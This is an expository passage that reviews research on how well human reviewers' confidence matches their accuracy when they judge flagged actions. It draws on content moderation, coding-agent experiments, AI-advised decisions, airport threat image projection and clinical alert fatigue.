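Judging a reviewer's decisions against those of another fallible person distorts calibration too. Suppose a reviewer and a checker are each right about 95% of actions and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of actions, so a perfectly calibrated reviewer who reports 95% confidence will appear overconfident by 4.5 percentage points. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often, and the reviewer may look better than they are. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which deals with calls to child maltreatment hotlines, tests its method on simulated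 experts under various assumptions about a bias they share.

The checker's errors matter most when harm is rare. If 1,000 approved actions include 5 harmful ones, and the checker wrongly labels 5% of the harmless ones as harmful, the check will report about 50 false misses and at most 5 real ones.

Moderators may not notice how often they disagree. Five of the eight Reddit moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought disagreements were rare, mostly because their teams were small or their rules simple. One who moderates r/ChangeMyView, a large debating forum, said that moderators very rarely know about each other's decisions. The logs of such forums mostly hold one decision per comment, so nobody can use them to detect disagreement either.

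### Expert panels

A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each of three judges is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time.

To measure how well the annotators agreed, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

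κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.50 overall, and between 0.36 (Spanish) and 0.65 (Turkish) in the eight language samples. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. For scams, raw agreement was above 97%, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across the languages, because chance alone would have produced agreement of about 96%.

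If no label had a majority, the annotators discussed the tweet. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, and corrected the label where necessary. The final labels therefore depended partly on one person's judgment, and this review could not catch hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

A panel takes up several moderators' time, so Venire is designed to reserve panels for the cases that need them. Its model predicts how each moderator would vote, and it recommends a panel when the predicted votes are split or go against the moderator's decision. In a simulation with five toxicity ratings per comment, sending just over 30% of comments to a panel produced decisions that matched the majority of raters nearly as often as sending every comment. When crowd workers applied a real r/ChangeMyView rule against rudeness, about 60% of comments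 had to go to a panel to get a similar result. Koshy and colleagues regard the task as purely subjective and don't assume there is a correct answer beyond the majority's judgment.

When six moderators tried the finished system, all of them started panels of colleagues when they felt unsure. This uses colleagues' time sensibly, but it is a poor way to collect reference answers for calibration because mistakes made with full confidence would rarely reach a panel. A team that wants to measure calibration has to draw cases at random from every level of confidence.

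### Appeals and complaints

Appeals could provide some of the evidence that outcomes don't, because people whose posts are removed have a reason to contest the removal. One moderator interviewed for *Venire* suggested using panels this way, to reverse decisions afterward instead of delaying them. But appeals mostly reveal false rejections, and only those that someone contests. The share of appeals that succeed will overstate how often moderators are wrong if people with strong cases appeal more often, and the number of reversals will understate it if most people don't appeal.

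Complaints about posts that are still online could reveal violations that reviewers missed, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) warn in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that anyone can flag a post without good reason, or even out of malice. Agent review has no real equivalent of the author who complains when a post is removed. If a user refuses a coding agent's command, the agent may propose another one, but this is not evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

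### Whose answer counts

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares three possible sources of reference answers for ten uncivil comments on AOL. An AI system first chose whether to publish each comment or hold it for approval. A professional moderator then decided whether to publish it. In a survey, 863 registered users said whether each comment should stay up.

The AI system and the professionals agreed on six of the ten. Users agreed with the AI system in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%, barely better than chance (the kappa for two judges was 0.086). On one hate speech comment, users split almost exactly in half. The survey didn't measure users' confidence, but a user who had reported being 65% sure every time would, on average, have been perfectly calibrated when judged against the AI system and overconfident by 11 percentage points when judged against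 the professionals.

These percentages may not apply elsewhere, because they come from only ten comments, shown without the surrounding conversation. The users' reasons may be more informative. In 35% of the decisions to publish, users agreed that the comment was toxic but didn't think it was bad enough to remove. They saw the same problem a stricter moderator might see, but had a higher threshold for removal. Barnoy argues that professionals should not count as a gold standard either, because their decisions also reflect their employer's legal and reputational risks.

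### When the experts split 70 to 30

Suppose that for each of 100 flagged actions, 70% of qualified experts would approve and 30% would reject. A reviewer approves all 100 and says "70% sure" each time. Whether this reviewer is calibrated depends on how we turn the experts' opinions into reference answers:

| Reference answer | Share of approvals marked correct | The reviewer appears |
|---|---|---|
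| One expert, chosen at random | 70% | Calibrated |
| Majority of three experts | 78% | Underconfident by 8 points |
| Majority of five experts | 84% | Underconfident by 14 points |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | Underconfident by 30 points |

A colleague who approved the same actions and said "100% sure" would be 30 points overconfident when scored against a single expert and perfectly calibrated when scored against the large panel. A majority vote turns a divided opinion into a definite answer, so scoring against it penalises anyone whose confidence reflected the division. To avoid this, an organisation can keep the experts' votes and compare the reviewer's confidence with the share who agreed. It should also tell reviewers in advance whether "correct" means agreeing with a typical colleague or with a panel's final ruling.

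Only some disagreements between experts should be treated this way. If experts disagree about the ".tmp" files because they don't know whether another copy exists, someone can check, and then there is a right answer. But more facts may not settle a disagreement about whether the assistant in Yan's experiment should have phoned the airport without being asked.

People may have trouble telling which cases will divide others. Koshy and colleagues told their crowd workers that six other people would judge the same comment, and paid them ten cents for correctly predicting whether at least five of the six would agree. The predictions were right 62% of the time, but the published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comments were contentious, so always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. The workers were lay people making yes-or-no predictions, and the experiment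 did not measure their confidence, but the result suggests that a reviewer may not know which decisions warrant a confidence of, say, 70%.

### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't specify which measure to use, which reference answers to use or which posts to test. When they wrote, the European Commission's draft reporting template included an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" without defining either.

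The choice of measure alone can hide a failure. In one test, a simple keyword filter was run on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

The reference answer is just as open, because the Act covers both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own rules, and a lawful post can still break those rules. A platform could draw the posts to test from everything visible or only from what users have reported. In a trial on six Reddit forums, Wei and colleagues sampled visible comments and looked for personal attacks. They estimated that moderation had removed at most 10% of the attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. The records of removed comments were incomplete, so the researchers had to assume that every removal was correct, which makes these figures upper limits.

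The reporting duty applies to automated tools, not the people who review their output. But a rule requiring companies to report the accuracy of human approvals would need to settle the same three questions.

### Planted test cases

An organisation doesn't need to search for reference answers if it puts cases with known answers into the queue. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection. While a screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, the software inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into some of them, typically 1% to 4%. It records whether the screener presses the alarm button, then reveals that the threat was artificial.

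In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many images it takes before differences between screeners' scores reflect skill more than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, required between 93 and 189 images per screener in a half-year. A reliability of 0.9, a better standard when a low score affects someone's job, required 481 on average.

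Screeners with better scores on planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle them through the checkpoint. But screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the planted images, so a screener who finds 90% of planted threats probably finds less than 90% of real ones. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic. Scores at the European airport also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they had learned to recognise the images.

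How many planted threats a screener catches also depends on their threshold for raising an alarm. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that some cabin baggage screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted image, while one raised alarms on 19% of such bags. For checked luggage, the software can show X-rays of whole bags, including harmless ones, so it can measure false alarms and therefore d′. A test for reviewers of agents would likewise need both harmful actions and harmless ones that look suspicious.

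Planting harmful actions in an agent's queue is technically simple if the harness discards the command whenever the reviewer approves it. Making the command believable is harder, because it has to fit the task the agent is working on. The tests also have to be frequent enough to detect more than gross inattention. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known positives in every 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if an annotator missed one. An annotator who misses one in five positives would pass this check 41% of the time.

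Neither airport study recorded how confident the screeners were. Even if a test did record confidence, its calibration result would not apply directly to ordinary work. The reviewer in the earlier example approved, with "90%" confidence, 30% of harmful actions and 61% of harmless ones. In a test where half the actions are harmful, those approvals would be correct only 67% of the time, which looks like severe overconfidence. If 1% of the actions were harmful and the reviewer judged them the same way, those approvals would be correct 99.5% of the time, which looks like underconfidence. Analysts therefore have to reweight the test results to match the real base rate before drawing a calibration curve.

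### How many cases it takes

The number of harmful actions needed to estimate one reviewer's miss rate follows from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the miss rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level. We don't know p in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 harmful actions.

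If 1% of ordinary flagged actions are harmful, a reviewer has to decide on about 9,600 of them to see 96 harmful ones, which takes roughly a year at 40 per working day. Someone also has to establish the reference answers for all 9,600, because nobody knows beforehand which 96 are harmful. Even then, a measured miss rate of 40% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 50%. Halving the margin of error to 5 points requires four times as many actions.

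Estimating a point on the calibration curve to the same margin takes far fewer decisions. It needs 96 at one confidence level, and the actions reviewed can be harmless. An organisation could therefore have a respectable calibration curve for a reviewer long before it can estimate how much harm the reviewer lets through.

To reduce the work of labelling, Wei and colleagues recommend having a classifier sort the cases by apparent risk. People then label more cases from the groups where the answers vary most and weight the results accordingly. In the six Reddit forums, this reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. An agent's risk classifier could do the same sorting, but each reviewer would still need to see 96 harmful actions. Pooling ten reviewers would reduce this to about ten each, but would measure only the team's average. Planting one test case in every 50 prompts would give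 a single reviewer 96 within 4,800 prompts, and the other prompts would need no reference answers.

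## Whether reviewers' confidence follows their correctness

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 experiment with hidden defects, 36 participants each asked a coding agent for six short Python functions, for a total of 216 tasks. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent before handing it over. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, and in another third it failed the supplied checks, with a comment explaining why. In the rest it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement in the task description, and handing over such code counts as a miss.

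The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

That would be less worrying if they had been much surer when they fixed the defect, but they were only slightly surer:

| Average confidence (1 to 5) | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
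|---|---|---|
| First round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |

The gaps of 0.18 and 0.28 are in the right direction but far too small to help a colleague decide which functions to recheck. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

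Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51.4% of the silent defects, up from 27.8%, while their average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. If a confidence rating of 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, their overconfidence fell from 51 percentage points to 26. Nearly all of that drop came from fixing more defects.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied a task closer to a plain choice between approving and rejecting. They asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions written by a language model described a function correctly. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. About half of the assertions were correct. Participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones (the miss rate).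 Pooled across participants, this gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a threshold of about 0.3, which means they had trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards approving.

Their confidence averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. The worst case involved a function that lists the elements two lists share. There, 92% recognised the correct assertion and only 10% caught the incorrect one, which looks plausible but fails if a shared element appears twice in the first list.

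### Time, thoroughness and where checking stopped

The time reviewers spent was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the difference exaggerates how much longer they spent looking. Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to repair, and the difference was smaller: they took 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they rejected and 97 on those they approved. On correct assertions, they took 108 seconds to reject and 103 to approve, so rejections being slower in general doesn't explain the whole gap.

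Time is a poor guide to correctness across different tasks, however. In the agent experiment, participants fixed the most silent defects (75%) in the task they finished fastest, at 6.1 minutes. A fixed minimum reading time would therefore flag the wrong approvals. Comparing a reviewer's time with that person's usual time for that kind of action seems more promising.

In the agent experiment, participants' ratings of their own thoroughness averaged 4.14 on defects they fixed and 3.49 on those they missed, a much wider gap than for confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings after the task, and someone who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough. A team that receives an approval needs to know whether the reviewer found nothing because there was nothing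 to find. Testing that would require comparing ratings on missed defects with ratings on correct code.

*Looks Fine to Me* also traces each of the 71 silent-defect tasks to the point where checking stopped:

| How far the participant got | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | Missed |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Missed |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 | Missed |
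| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | Missed |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 | Missed |
| Tested the right requirement, recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 | Fixed |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 | Fixed |

In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero.

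In 37 of the 43 misses, the participant had done some checking beyond what the experiment required, which may partly explain why they felt so sure. A test that passes whether or not the defect is present should not change a reviewer's confidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the code is correct. If the code passes a generic test that the faulty version would also pass, the estimate should stay at 70%. If it passes a refund test that correct code always passes and faulty code passes only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%. Both tests take effort and end in a pass, so reviewers may well find them equally reassuring.

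### Harder cases, nearly the same confidence

In one experiment, doctors' confidence also fell far less than their accuracy when cases were harder. The 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, receiving the history, the examination and the test results in stages. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If those ratings are read as percentages, the doctors were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. The more confident doctors were, the fewer additional tests they asked for. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis of a hard case may therefore not order the test that would reveal the mistake.

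Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and on very easy questions it often turns into underconfidence. Overconfidence is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so if accuracy drops by 50 points and confidence by 8, overconfidence grows by 42. If the internists' linear trend continued to easier cases, their confidence would match their accuracy on cases that about 75% of them got right, and they would be underconfident on anything easier.

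Physiotherapists in the study *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* seem to have been underconfident on an easy case and overconfident on two harder ones. Their average confidence was 75.7 out of 100 on the easy case, 61.9 on the medium one and 62.6 on the difficult one. The most popular diagnosis for each case was chosen by 94.5%, 44.1% and 41.7% of participants, respectively. If those diagnoses were correct, which seems likely, confidence was 19 points too low on the easy case, 18 points too high on the medium one and 21 points too high on the difficult one.

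Part of the effect can be a statistical artefact, because stated confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right. If researchers sort cases by how many people got them wrong, even people without any overall bias will look overconfident on the hard cases and underconfident on the easy ones. This noise can't explain why the internists were overconfident on both hard and easy cases, though. The choice of cases also matters, because silent defects are designed to mislead reviewers. People who miss them are probably more overconfident than they would be on a random sample of an agent's work.

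The hard–easy effect is a problem for systems that send only the difficult cases to a person. Someone who is well calibrated across all of an agent's requests would probably be overconfident on the few that an automatic reviewer passes on to them.

People may be better at judging how hard a case is than whether they got it right. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that medical residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy. Yet the residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and said they had put more effort into those cases. In a study of facial melanoma, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, accuracy did not seem to follow confidence but was roughly in line with rated difficulty.

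It might therefore be more useful to ask reviewers how hard a decision was than how sure they are. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 3% figure compares residents with one another, whereas the complexity ratings compare right and wrong diagnoses by the same residents. Confidence might have done better in the second kind of comparison.

### How an AI's verdict moves confidence

Reviewers rarely judge an agent's action without seeing a machine's assessment of it. The agent proposed the action, presumably because it rated that action the best next step, and a classifier may also have scored it.

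Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment on how a language model's suggestions affect people who label text. Annotators (350 in the published version, 410 in an earlier one) read excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccination and chose the themes that applied. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by the model. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but those who saw them reported more confidence in their answers.

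They also took the suggestions. When annotators worked unaided, a majority of the five people who read each excerpt chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. This rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display, among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions. The failure rate on simple comprehension questions, 11.6% overall, did not change significantly, so confidence rose without any sign of better understanding. But the task had no single right answer, and annotators rated their confidence only once, for the whole session, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

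Panels that supply reference answers should vote before they see the AI's suggestions, because those suggestions can influence their answers. When Schroeder and colleagues marked GPT-4 against unaided annotators, its F1 score (a performance measure from 0 to 1) was 0.47, compared with 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. A reviewer who confidently agreed with the AI would look well calibrated against the second group, because the same suggestions had influenced both the reviewer and the panel.

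#### Borrowed confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also affect people's confidence in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they recorded their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People working without it were right 64% of the time.

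In the middle stage, participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence, and it stayed closer to that average in the last stage, after the AI was removed. Telling people after each answer whether they were right weakened the effect. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any move towards the AI's confidence took them further from their real accuracy.

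Practice alone could account for some of the change, because every group saw the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's level came down, but extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle anyway. They also report that the correlation between participants' accuracy and confidence disappeared, falling from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 and then 0.03. But a correlation of 0.17 is already very weak, and two independent samples of 270 people would show correlations as far apart as 0.17 and 0.06 nearly one time in five by chance.

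Some participants also gave a final answer after seeing the AI's advice. Their average confidence in these answers was typically within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. This can be reasonable, because their final answers matched the AI's in 88% of cases, and someone who follows advice that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure. It becomes a mistake when they carry that confidence over to judgements they make alone. Similarly, a reviewer who mostly confirms an accurate classifier's verdicts can be confident in the joint result, but this is little evidence of how well they would catch what the classifier let through.

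#### When the AI's confidence is informative

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering, participants saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of the puzzles and described its confidence as high, medium or low. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where high confidence went with right advice and low confidence with wrong advice. It rose by 2 points on puzzles where this pairing was reversed.

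Some of that gap comes from the design, since anyone who trusts confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do well on the first set and badly on the second. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the sets may also have differed in difficulty. Fregosi and colleagues describe the helpful labels as well calibrated, but they used words like "high" and "low", which vary something closer to confidence discrimination. They also recorded participants' confidence before and after the advice, but reported it only as part of a combined score for how well participants relied on the AI.

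Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, isolate confidence discrimination and work out how much it should help. Suppose a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability θ. The AI's confidence, measured in log-odds, forms two bell curves of equal width, one for its right answers and one for its wrong ones, with averages d standard deviations apart. The best policy is to follow the AI whenever its confidence makes it more likely to be right than the person. This gives:

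Final accuracy = h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / d − d / 2

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The first term covers the answers the person keeps, and the second covers the AI's correct answers the person adopts. The area under the ROC curve for the AI's confidence is Φ(d / √2).

In the experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The predictions below come from putting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula.

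| AI's accuracy | Area for the AI's confidence | People alone | Predicted with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was the least accurate of the five, but people did as well with it as with any of the others, because they could tell from its confidence which answers to ignore. This suggests that a classifier's score can be worth showing to people who review agent actions, even if the classifier is often wrong, as long as the score distinguishes its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

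The formula assumes that people are equally sure of all their own answers. Someone who tended to be surer when they were right could beat it by keeping the answers they were surest of. No group beat it by more than a point. Participants may have gained little from their own confidence, or they may have gained something and lost it by misusing the AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers collected participants' confidence ratings, which could help settle this, but they don't analyse them.

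#### A shift that accuracy doesn't show

Advice can also change how much evidence people want before they decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI tools but received no recommendation.

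Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, depending on what came with the recommendation. In the group with tools but no recommendation, it was only 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to the threshold.

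These participants were looking for a theme, not for harm, so it isn't clear which way an agent's proposal would push a reviewer. Suppose it acts as a recommendation to approve and shifts the threshold by 0.34 toward approval. The reviewer from the earlier example, who caught 12 of 20 harmful actions, would then catch about 9. Overall accuracy would still rise from 75% to 82%, because the reviewer would reject fewer harmless actions. If average confidence stayed at 82.5%, mean overconfidence would almost disappear, and the reviewer would look better calibrated while missing more than half of the harmful actions. Benk and Miller don't report how confident their participants were, so we can't tell whether people notice such a shift in themselves.

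### What confidence seems to rest on

If reviewers' confidence comes mostly from something other than being right, passing checks are an obvious candidate. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the tests and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct". But participants had to pass the checks before they could hand over a solution, so every confidence rating came after a pass. We can't tell from the experiment how much lower confidence would have been without one. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same faulty code and show the check results to only one group.

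The absence of a visible failure is a related possible explanation. Seeing a failure seemed to make participants look harder, at least briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the second figure comes from just six people, and participants did about as well before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). These results also measure how well participants caught defects, so they don't show that a failure lowers confidence or that a run of successes raises it.

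Agreement with the AI is a more reasonable basis for confidence, if the person and the AI reached their answers independently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. Their averages imply that people were right about 85% of the time when their own answer matched the AI's, and only about 38% of the time when it didn't. So it makes sense for people to be much less sure of an answer that differs from the AI's.

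People don't seem to draw the second conclusion. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and in 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, but people who knew when they were likely to be wrong would have switched far more selectively.

It isn't certain that agreement with an AI makes people more confident. In Li and colleagues' experiment, average confidence was 3.3 points away from the AI's when the final answer agreed with it and 6.8 points away when it didn't. These distances show that people who agree with an AI adopt something like its confidence, but not whether their own confidence rises or falls as a result. Agreement is also much weaker evidence of correctness when it isn't independent. In the agent experiment, some participants had the agent that wrote the code also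 handle the edge cases or write the tests. An agent that has misread a requirement may well write a test that repeats the misreading.

The clearest experimental evidence concerns descriptions that leave something out. Kaufman and Murali attached different comments to the same code assertions and varied at random who saw which. When a comment omitted one of the assertion's conditions, average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 and accuracy was 54%, compared with 3.99 and 63% with no comment. The difference in confidence is statistically significant, though they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The drop in accuracy is significant only in comparison with complete comments. An incomplete comment is easier to understand than the code it describes, and people may mistake understanding the comment for understanding the code. Approval prompts carry the same risk if they describe a deletion clearly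 but don't list the files.

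## How the number and repetition of alerts affect review

The programmers who looked for hidden defects in an agent's code made only six decisions each. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied clinicians who typically received more than 4,000 reminders and 1,000 drug alerts a year. The reminders suggested routine care such as a vaccine or a screening test, and the drug alerts warned of an interaction or an allergy. People who see this many alerts often stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

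Studies of alert fatigue have mostly recorded what reviewers did, sometimes whether they were right, and almost never how sure they were. They can therefore show accuracy falling as the number of alerts grows, but not whether confidence falls too, so they provide only indirect evidence about calibration.

### Overload and desensitization

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two explanations. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort, especially when many of the alerts are uninformative. The other is desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. An organisation can reduce overload by removing useless alerts, whereas desensitization might call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

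The researchers tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to be the cause.

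These results are consistent with overload, but they compare different clinicians and don't track how each clinician's responses change over a busy day. Clinicians whose patients trigger many reminders may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues treat a repeat as a sign of an uninformative alert, but a repeated alert is also more familiar, so desensitization could also explain the finding on repeats.

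Ancker and colleagues tested separately for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinics had used the same software for years, so some clinicians may have stopped reading its reminders before these six appeared. Desensitization therefore remains possible, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

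The drug alerts are a closer match to flagged actions because they concern an order the clinician is about to place. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further, which made the effects of volume and repetition hard to measure. The first decision seemed to strongly affect later ones. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 58.4% for those who accepted it the first time.

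Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). The doctors described both mechanisms. Some found it tiring to work out what an alert meant, while others had stopped reading. One doctor would read an alert the first time and forget by the next day which drugs it mentioned, but added, "I just know that this is not relevant to me." The doctor was confident about a type of alert and applied that confidence to individual cases without looking at them.

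### When overriding is the right decision

Even when doctors override 99% of alerts, someone has to check the patients' records to find out how many of those overrides were wrong. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Where experts judged the overrides, they considered between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

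One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The last column below multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that the experts judged inappropriate:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
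| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the kidney alerts led to more than ten times as many inappropriate overrides. A hospital that monitored only the override rate would have missed this difference.

It is also uncertain which overrides are appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as Nanji's study. It sampled the prescribers who overrode the most, yet its experts judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study. Different alerts or different criteria may explain the gap. The experts within each study agreed closely (kappas of 0.84 and 0.89), so close agreement on one panel doesn't mean another would reach the same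 verdicts.

Doctors often have good reason to override a correct alert. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists checked 647 alerts at a German hospital, nearly all of which the software had rated severe. They found 535 correct but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, a warning that two drugs together can raise potassium is true, but it may not matter for a patient whose potassium is normal. A doctor who overrode all 647 alerts without reading them would have been right 84% of the time, much like the reviewer in the earlier example who approved everything.

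Reviewers can override alerts automatically even when most of the overrides are justified. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts in one year at a large hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, often after staff had recorded the allergy, which is good evidence that many of the alerts were unnecessary. But the override rate was almost the same for patients who had received the drug before (98.9%) and those with no record of receiving it (98.8%). If prescribers had been weighing each case, we would expect a larger difference. Masud and colleagues consider automatic clicking a possible explanation, and doctors at the hospital told them that they sometimes pick a meaningless reason to get past an alert.

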